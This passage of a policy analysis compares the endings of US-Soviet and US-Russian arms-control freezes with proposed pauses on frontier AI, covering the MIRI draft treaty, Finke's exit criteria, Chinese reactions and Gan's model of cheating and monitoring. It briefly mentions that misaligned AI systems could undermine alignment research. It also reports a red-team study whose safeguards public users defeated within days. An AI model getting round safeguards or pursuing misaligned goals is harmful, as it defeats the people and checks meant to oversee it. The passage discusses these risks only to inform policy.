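- A new missile submarine, later called Trident, would be ready to deploy. Its missile had a range of 4,000 nautical miles, which would expand the area of ocean it could fire from about ninefold.
- The B-1 bomber would be nearly ready.
- Engineers would have finished developing a defence for missile silos.

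According to the notes, this would encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate, since it would face new American weapons just as the limits ended. In 1967 American officials had opposed an early exit from the NPT because other states might prepare for it, but five years later the White House expected to gain a bargaining advantage by preparing for the limits to expire.

The five-year term seems to have made the unequal limits on offensive weapons easier for Washington to accept. The ABM Treaty's limits, which were equal, were permanent. The term was also short because both governments regarded the offensive weapons agreement as incomplete and had promised to negotiate a fuller one. In a formal statement on 9 May 1972, the United States linked the two agreements, saying that failure to reach the fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

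The White House expected critics to object that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs but the United States could not catch up in launchers. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness told Congress that the agreements were "basically promissory", because their supporters defended them mainly as a first step towards better ones.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, put this complaint into legislation. Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972 with his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that did not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. Congress thus accepted lower numbers for five years but said it did not want to accept them again. Japan's navy had felt much the same about its ratio, but Jackson's demand was easier to meet because the Soviet Union had reason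 to bargain for limits on American warheads and bombers.

### What happened under the freeze

Both countries kept adding strategic warheads, which the freeze allowed, and the United States added more. By American estimates of the time, the United States went from about 5,700 in 1972 to about 8,500 in 1977, and the Soviet Union from about 2,500 to 4,000.

But the American lead in MIRVs was shorter than Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had expected. The Wilson Center paper *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that they gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975, on missiles that were often larger than the American ones. The United States still had 496 submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles against 128 Soviet ones, according to data agreed for the SALT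 II treaty of 1979 (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). The Soviet Union had moved slightly ahead in land-based launchers for MIRVed missiles.

The new American weapons were not ready by October 1977 either. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 that June. The Trident missile entered service in 1979, and the first Trident submarine followed in 1981. The United States never deployed the improved defence for its silos. Preparing for expiry is harder than it looks in a plan, because budgets and engineering problems don't follow the treaty's timetable.

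### Staying within the limits after 1977

Jackson's demand for equality shaped the next agreement. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on its outline, which the Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* reproduces. The new agreement would start when the Interim Agreement ended in October 1977, last until the end of 1985 and be based on "equality and equal security". Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be equipped with MIRVs.

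The two governments hoped to finish the treaty in 1975 but were still negotiating in September 1977, with the freeze due to end on 3 October. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep honouring the limits during the talks, provided the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union made a similar announcement two days later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The limits then continued without any treaty obligation. The United States did not use the missed deadline to leave the ABM Treaty and stayed in it until 2002.

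Both sides could see that another agreement was close. In the same week Carter met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko offered to cut the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250, and the two men's proposed limits for MIRVed missiles were close, at 1,250 and 1,200. Gromyko thought the work had entered "the home stretch".

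Some of the freeze's inequality remained. Carter told Gromyko that the limits would be equal on every item except very large missiles, of which the Soviet Union would keep 308. He wanted the lower figure of 1,200 partly to offset this, because it would leave more room for bombers carrying cruise missiles. In November Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the new treaty would set equal totals and make the Soviet Union dismantle about 300 launchers and bombers, while American programmes went ahead as planned (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978)).

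Both sides could also continue the freeze without giving up much while they waited for a treaty that looked likely. The United States had no new launchers ready to add, and the Soviet Union already had more launchers than the United States and could keep fitting MIRVs to its missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the Senate never voted on it. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. President Ronald Reagan ended this arrangement in 1986, after the treaty would have expired. Even then, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, he said that if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. Informal restraint had lasted almost nine years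 beyond the five-year term of the 1972 Interim Agreement.

### New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia had a large advantage, China's arsenal, or warheads in storage. Both countries could therefore prepare to expand by storing spare warheads for missiles that were not fully loaded.

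New START had a ten-year term, and the parties could extend it once by up to five years. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to include China and shorter-range weapons. That October Russia offered a one-year extension with a freeze on all warheads, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify the freeze. President Joe Biden took office 16 days before the treaty would have expired and agreed with Russia to extend it for the full five years. No further extension was allowed, so the limits would then lapse by default.

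Verification broke down before the limits expired. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own data. The last figures both sides supplied under the treaty date from September 2022, when the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. The State Department later said it could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit.

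On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for one more year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance. The two governments had made a similar arrangement in September 1977. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but the United States did not formally accept it before the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead of an extension. The Russian foreign ministry considered both countries free of the limits. A few days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would continue to respect them as long as the United States did.

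American preparations had been public for some time. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to load stored warheads onto missiles, largely because of China's build-up. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert tubes to take missiles again, but barred the Navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty's end.

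It is hard to know how many warheads either country has deployed since. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, and neither government is still required to tell the other. Either country could load stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to submarine missiles would take months, and adding them to hundreds of land-based missiles would probably take a year or more. A build-up could therefore begin well before other governments were sure of it.

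### Why the endings differed

The only clear surge came under a halt with no end date. When Eisenhower's dated promise ran out in 1959, neither government resumed testing. The Soviet government could later prepare for its September 1961 tests without the Americans knowing when they would begin. A fixed end date removes that advantage because both sides know it in advance, but it also lets both plan for the expiry, as the White House did in 1972 and Congress did in 2025.

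An end date also matters less if neither state can quickly do much once the limit is gone. When the launcher freeze ended in October 1977, an extra missile silo or submarine would have taken years to build. When the test moratorium ended in 1961, the Soviet Union had devices ready to explode, and when New START lapsed in 2026, both countries had warheads in storage. The lapse of New START is in this respect more like the end of the moratorium than the end of the freeze, even though Russia's offer resembled the promises of 1977.

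Those promises were also easier to check. The 1972 freeze relied entirely on satellites and other "national technical means", which could count launchers whether or not a treaty was in force. New START's warhead limit depended on inspections and data exchanges, which had already stopped, so an informal promise to keep to 1,550 warheads gave the other side much less assurance.

Expectations of a successor treaty probably mattered as much as any of this. When the freeze ran out, Carter and Gromyko had only a few numbers left to settle in the next treaty, and either side could have lost it by building more weapons. In February 2026 the two governments had no draft treaty to lose, and the United States wanted the next one to include China, which had never accepted a limit on its arsenal and was still expanding it.

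## How proposed AI freezes would end

The last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons lapsed in February 2026. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has never been subject to an international limit, and no freeze was in force as of December 2026.

Several heads of leading AI companies nevertheless want to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios. Governments have been more hesitant. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported low expectations of any serious accord when China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington later that month.

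### The size of the American lead

A freeze would hold the present ranking in place, so its terms depend on how far ahead of China the United States is. Most estimates fall between six and nine months. Volz and Metz gave around six months as the usual view of Western experts. In April, the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The most recent estimate, from 27 November, is that they may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites as reasons American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

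According to some sources, America's lead has almost gone. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding. But Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That could still mean a lead of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

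The current gap between American and Chinese models may also be the wrong number for judging a freeze or slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Chinese developers have their own chips, data and researchers, but they also gain from smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. To the extent that they depend on American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

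### Proposals with a number of months or years

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter did not specify who would decide whether the protocols were good enough for training to resume.

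No leading lab paused, so the question never came up. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations in a training run), and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 such models. That count comes from the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence.

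In a second public statement, in late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

Plan A has a much longer timetable than the 2023 letter. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in July 2026 as a detailed scenario, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029 and delay it to 2040. They hold AI to about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers work on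 alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

The proposed treaty would slow the AI race but still advance work on aligning and controlling AI, according to a reader's *Executive summary*. The governments would also let each other see all AI research. Another commentary, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as the main way they would decide on the rules. Sharing research would help in 2039, because both governments would have the same evidence on whether alignment had succeeded. But a date is easier to keep in a scenario than in a treaty, because a scenario also specifies how the research turns out and how each government interprets it. Real negotiators would have to settle what happens if Washington thinks the work is finished and Beijing does not.

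On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for American legislation on frontier AI. Under one of them, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

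This would slow development rather than freeze it, because work continues during the wait. A new waiting period starts with each much stronger model, so the rule itself has no end date. When a wait ends, the company may go ahead. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training, but the company would benefit if officials did not use it.

The wait would apply to American companies but not to their Chinese rivals. Suppose each wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down. A seven-month American lead would last through two new models and disappear during the wait for the third. With 14-day waits, it would last through 15 models. This calculation overstates the loss, since a company's researchers and older models would keep working during the wait, and slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy.

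### A freeze of unlimited duration

MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed proposal without an end date. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the ban would allow (Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1), but people could keep using them. Inspectors would monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips.

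The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power alone would not stop capabilities from advancing. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, the total reduction would be a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that would need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

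Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration". A party may leave on the same "extraordinary events" grounds as under the NPT, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. The larger difference is that, during the notice period, a departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently inoperable. If it works towards superintelligence after leaving, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

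A state that obeyed this clause would therefore gain very little by leaving. But a government determined to race would have little reason to surrender its chips before leaving, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

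Their conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record of solving problems over several years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

Governments might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. Article XV contains none of these conditions, so meeting them would not automatically end the freeze. They are guidance for the two governments, which would still have to agree to change the treaty.

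Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they favor allowing a longer one. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments would also need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment. A treaty that allows a long halt can still end early if the work goes well.

One objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones might be misaligned, which would make it dangerous to rely on their help. Since then, AI has taken on a much larger share of research, which weakens the first point more than the second.

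Their argument is a convincing reason not to promise that restrictions will end after five years. It is less convincing about how easy it would be to stop early, because both governments would have to agree, and one of them might prefer the freeze for reasons unrelated to safety. They also admit that the agreement may not last as long as it should. If a secret project seemed close to superintelligence, leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

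### Finke's comparison of ways to end a freeze

Lennart Finke's July 2026 workshop paper is about how an AI agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on the computing power used to train a model. In this scenario, other states have less capability, though enough to matter, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. The main penalty for cheating is therefore damage to a state's reputation. Finke imagines raising the limit in steps, as conditions for relaxing it are met, until it no longer restricts anyone.

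The paper first reviews precedents: the START nuclear treaty of 1991 and its successors, the Washington naval treaty, the NPT, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None contains a test for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied state may leave. A party to the Paris Agreement, for example, had to wait three years and then give a year's notice, and the 2017 treaty does not let a state leave while it is fighting a war. The survey contains some errors, such as giving the NPT's notice period as six months, but they do not affect this finding.

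Finke then proposes four criteria for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** whether it tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** whether all parties can tell without dispute that it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier agreements have used it successfully.

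Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about sovereignty and being able to verify the condition. The table gives Finke's grades for seven approaches, with the criteria in order of importance.

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
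|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

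A fixed date scores high on verifiability because nobody has to inspect a laboratory or interpret an experiment to know that it has passed. It scores low on accuracy because it arrives regardless of what researchers have learned. Under a five-year limit, the world would forgo three years of benefits if researchers solved alignment in year two, and if they were still stuck in year five, the limit would end while the danger remained. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal could spend the term preparing to expand, which would increase the risk at expiry.

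Progress in preparedness is the only approach with a high grade for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or economic upheaval. The parties could appoint a council of experts to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more willing to take risks. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a system meets safety requirements or fully explain its outputs from its internal workings.

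Even a narrow test can give a misleading result. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers tried to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. After the system opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

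The other approaches can also be manipulated. A group that wanted the freeze to continue could cause AI incidents on purpose. If a global project had to include a particular state, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. Some of the grades are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, yet acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Where an agreement has no relaxation condition, the paper rates the precedent as low in its text but medium in its table.

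Finke recommends combining a time limit with conditions for relaxing the restrictions. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organization to propose the conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The idea comes from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research without limiting any emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

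A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the leading signatories and started building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so the signatories would have time to respond. If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

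### Who gains from a deadlock

Suppose Finke's agreement took effect on 1 January 2028. The new organization would have until the end of 2032 to propose its conditions, and all 33 signatories (the 32 NATO members and China) would have to accept them. If they all accepted, the limit on computing power would stay until the conditions were met and then rise in steps. Otherwise, they could extend the agreement to 1 January 2035. The paper does not cover what happens if they also disagree about the extension, but the agreement "should end after 5 years", so the limits would presumably lapse.

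The default would therefore favour any signatory that wanted to escape the limits. It could call every proposed condition too strict or too lax and refuse the extension. It could also delay setting up the organization, leaving nothing to vote on in 2032. The governments most worried about AI would have to offer that signatory something to stay. In that case Finke's plan would end like a freeze with a fixed date, even though the paper gives such a freeze a low grade for accuracy.

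Finke requires all parties to agree so that the organization cannot impose conditions that some governments find reckless or excessive. The paper suggests that if unanimity seemed too unlikely, the parties could let a smaller group decide. If that group were the United States and China, there would be two vetoes instead of 33, but either country could still end the limits by refusing to agree.

Under MIRI's draft, the same disagreement would keep the limits in place. Its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can amend the treaty only by consensus, and the review conferences held every three years would not change that rule. A technical body can adjust the training thresholds, subject to the council's veto. In an emergency the body's director-general can change them alone, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Deadlock would favour whichever government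 was more worried about superintelligence, or expected to lose a race to build it. The other could leave only by giving a year's notice and surrendering its chips.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides this power differently. Every party must still accept an amendment, but a 15-member council can change the training thresholds by majority vote. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough. The United States and China could both oppose a higher threshold and still lose the vote. This would make the freeze easier to relax but perhaps make either country less willing to sign.

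## Would a dated AI freeze reassure the follower or start a rush?

A fixed end date would spare the United States and China an argument over whether a freeze had achieved its purpose. It might also make a freeze easier for China to accept, as the 1936 expiry date made the cruiser limits easier for Japan to accept in 1930. But both countries would know years ahead when the race would resume, and their computing power could keep growing in the meantime.

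### What a date offers the state behind

In several earlier agreements, the follower stood to gain something new at expiry, such as larger coffee quotas or Japan's freedom to build ships as large as anyone's. A freeze on AI training would take away China's existing freedom to build better models and try to catch up. When the freeze ended, China would get that freedom back and still be six to nine months behind.

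A follower could still want such a freeze. It might think an unrestrained race endangers everyone, or plan to use the time to build up whatever the freeze doesn't cover. China lags in advanced chips, but if it spent two years building chip factories and power stations while no new American models appeared, it could end up better placed than before. American negotiators would see this too, and would want the freeze to cover chips or end early.

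Chinese officials and scholars have objected mainly to preserving the American lead, and have said little about how long a pause should last. They were responding to Amodei's September essay, which also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, replied in the same article that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". Henry Owen noticed much the same fear among non-nuclear states in 1967.

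Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told them that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted help with safety while restricting China's access to compute.

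Others doubted that the Americans meant it. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, argued in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would slow down. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same American companies were adding computing power and new models. Ma's prediction now looks weaker, because by the end of November both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some of their internal work, though neither had stopped.

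In October the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji quoted Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that Chinese developers probably feel the risks of AI much less than American ones do, and that their first task is to catch up faster. Xu expected them to reach the same judgment as the American companies once they are advanced enough to sense the dangers. On this view, China might accept restraint once it has caught up, but a freeze now would come too early.

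At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and no limit on innovation. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a more cautious member of the same panel, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it.

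After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, and Trump said that both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), an analysis from an American think tank, argues that Chinese officials are weighing speed against the Communist Party's control of information, whereas Americans are weighing it against safety. Also in September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six kinds of AI risk. He recommended stronger party leadership and better monitoring, but no slowdown.

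On 8 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a newer remark by Amodei, who now favoured a global, verifiable pause that included China but thought it very unlikely. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected the pause. Mao called for "genuine multilateralism" and for measures to keep AI under control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

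These statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Several come from Global Times, a state-run newspaper that chooses which experts to quote. Most respond to a plan designed to keep China behind, and nobody in government had offered Beijing a freeze that bound both countries equally and ended on a set date. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)), but that doesn't show how it would respond to one it had helped to write. Still, an end date alone would not answer the objection that Xin and Ma share, because China would still be behind when the freeze ended.

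The Americans would worry instead that China might cheat. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the researcher Muhammad Amir asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not check. He thinks a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating.

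### How fast a follower could catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, treats that suspicion as a problem of time, asking how long a country has to answer a rival's secret advance and how that changes during a pause. The inputs are illustrative. Most of the timings come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumed, without evidence to draw on, how much governments value each outcome. The resulting dates show how the parts of the problem fit together and are not forecasts.

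In the model, the follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy each month and depends increasingly on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

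A simpler version with constant speeds shows why the time doubles. Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The follower then needs

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times the original lead to catch up. With *u* at 3.9, this comes to 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2. A follower that copied nothing would need only six months, because it would lose nothing when the leader stopped.

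Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. In a pause that both countries respect, they stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that begins cheating later therefore starts with the same model but more compute. It would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The longer both countries respect the pause, the less time the leader would have to respond to cheating, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same.

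### When monitoring costs too much

A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. This is the same Prisoner's Dilemma as in Fearon's account of enforcement. If inspectors expose the secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.

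Let *q* be the chance that inspectors find a cheating country's programme before the follower catches up. A country that cheats can expect 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is no better than the 2.5 it would get from a joint pause when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Halving the time before the follower catches up doubles the monitoring needed to reach that chance. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. The table follows from Gan's results.

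| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, a period Gan calls the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

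Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, while doubling it makes the agreement fail on the first day. The speed of the response also matters, since a leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

The two governments could also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth more and cheating would be less tempting, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

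The game's general pattern is more reliable than its dates. Gan's game uses lower catastrophe risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a full race carries an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the scenario's figures, a leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous than the scenario assumes, a pause is worth so little that, at the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation ends almost immediately.

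The 32 percent standard is also very lenient. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If governments wanted to hold the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent, each would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, by Gan's formula, which is more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A defence ministry that believed its country's survival depended on catching a breakout would probably want the stricter standard, and at that cost it would advise against signing.

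Xu expected Chinese developers to share the American view of the risks once they had caught up, but the model implies that enforcement would become harder as China became more willing to agree. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind in capability needs only 4.4 months to catch up. That is less than 6.9 months, so no agreement could start at the baseline cost.

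If the United States could halve the rate of diffusion, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would raise the figure from 12 months to 13.3. Tighter security at American companies and restrictions on chip sales would therefore give Washington more time to respond, but Chinese commentators see these restrictions as evidence that the United States wants to contain China.

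### What changes as the end approaches

In Gan's model, an end date protects the leader in one respect, by limiting its exposure to cheating. The leader is exposed for the time it needs to detect and answer cheating or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter. If the pause ends first, the leader restarts on schedule while it is still ahead. At month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, the follower would need all 4.2 remaining months to catch up, so a secret programme begun later could not overtake the leader before the restart.

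According to the last-round argument, the incentive to comply with a freeze is weakest just before it ends. This assumes that cheating brings an immediate gain. A breakout in AI takes months to produce an advantage, and a nearby end date leaves less time for that before rivals can resume work.

A shorter pause might therefore hold to the end where a longer one would not. With Gan's baseline figures, monitoring would become too expensive at month 18.9. In a 24-month pause, a follower would have too little time left to overtake from about month 16 or 17, so there would be no gap in protection. The longest pause without a gap would be about 26 months (18.9 plus 6.9). A 36-month pause would leave a gap of about 13 months, from month 18.9 to month 31.8. The five-year pause in Plan A would leave a gap of more than three years unless monitoring became cheaper or the two governments strengthened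 the terms.

This calculation counts only attempts to overtake the leader during the pause. A follower that cheated for the last four months would restart much closer to the leader than it should, and might cheat for that reason. Gan acknowledges that the model does not put a value on every way a pause can expire. The model also treats each review date separately, so it leaves out the possibility that both governments foresee the failure at month 18.9 and start cheating earlier.

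Even a successful breakout may not change who wins. In the model, if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end, the follower passes the leader after a year. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. The leader restarts at month 36 and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader restarts.

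A follower that kept its promises would have even worse prospects. After waiting three years, it would resume a race that, by these figures, it would not have led even if it had cheated undetected throughout the freeze. If Chinese officials expected anything like this, an end date would do little to reassure them. They would care more about what happened to the two countries' compute during the freeze.

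### Computing power stored up during a freeze

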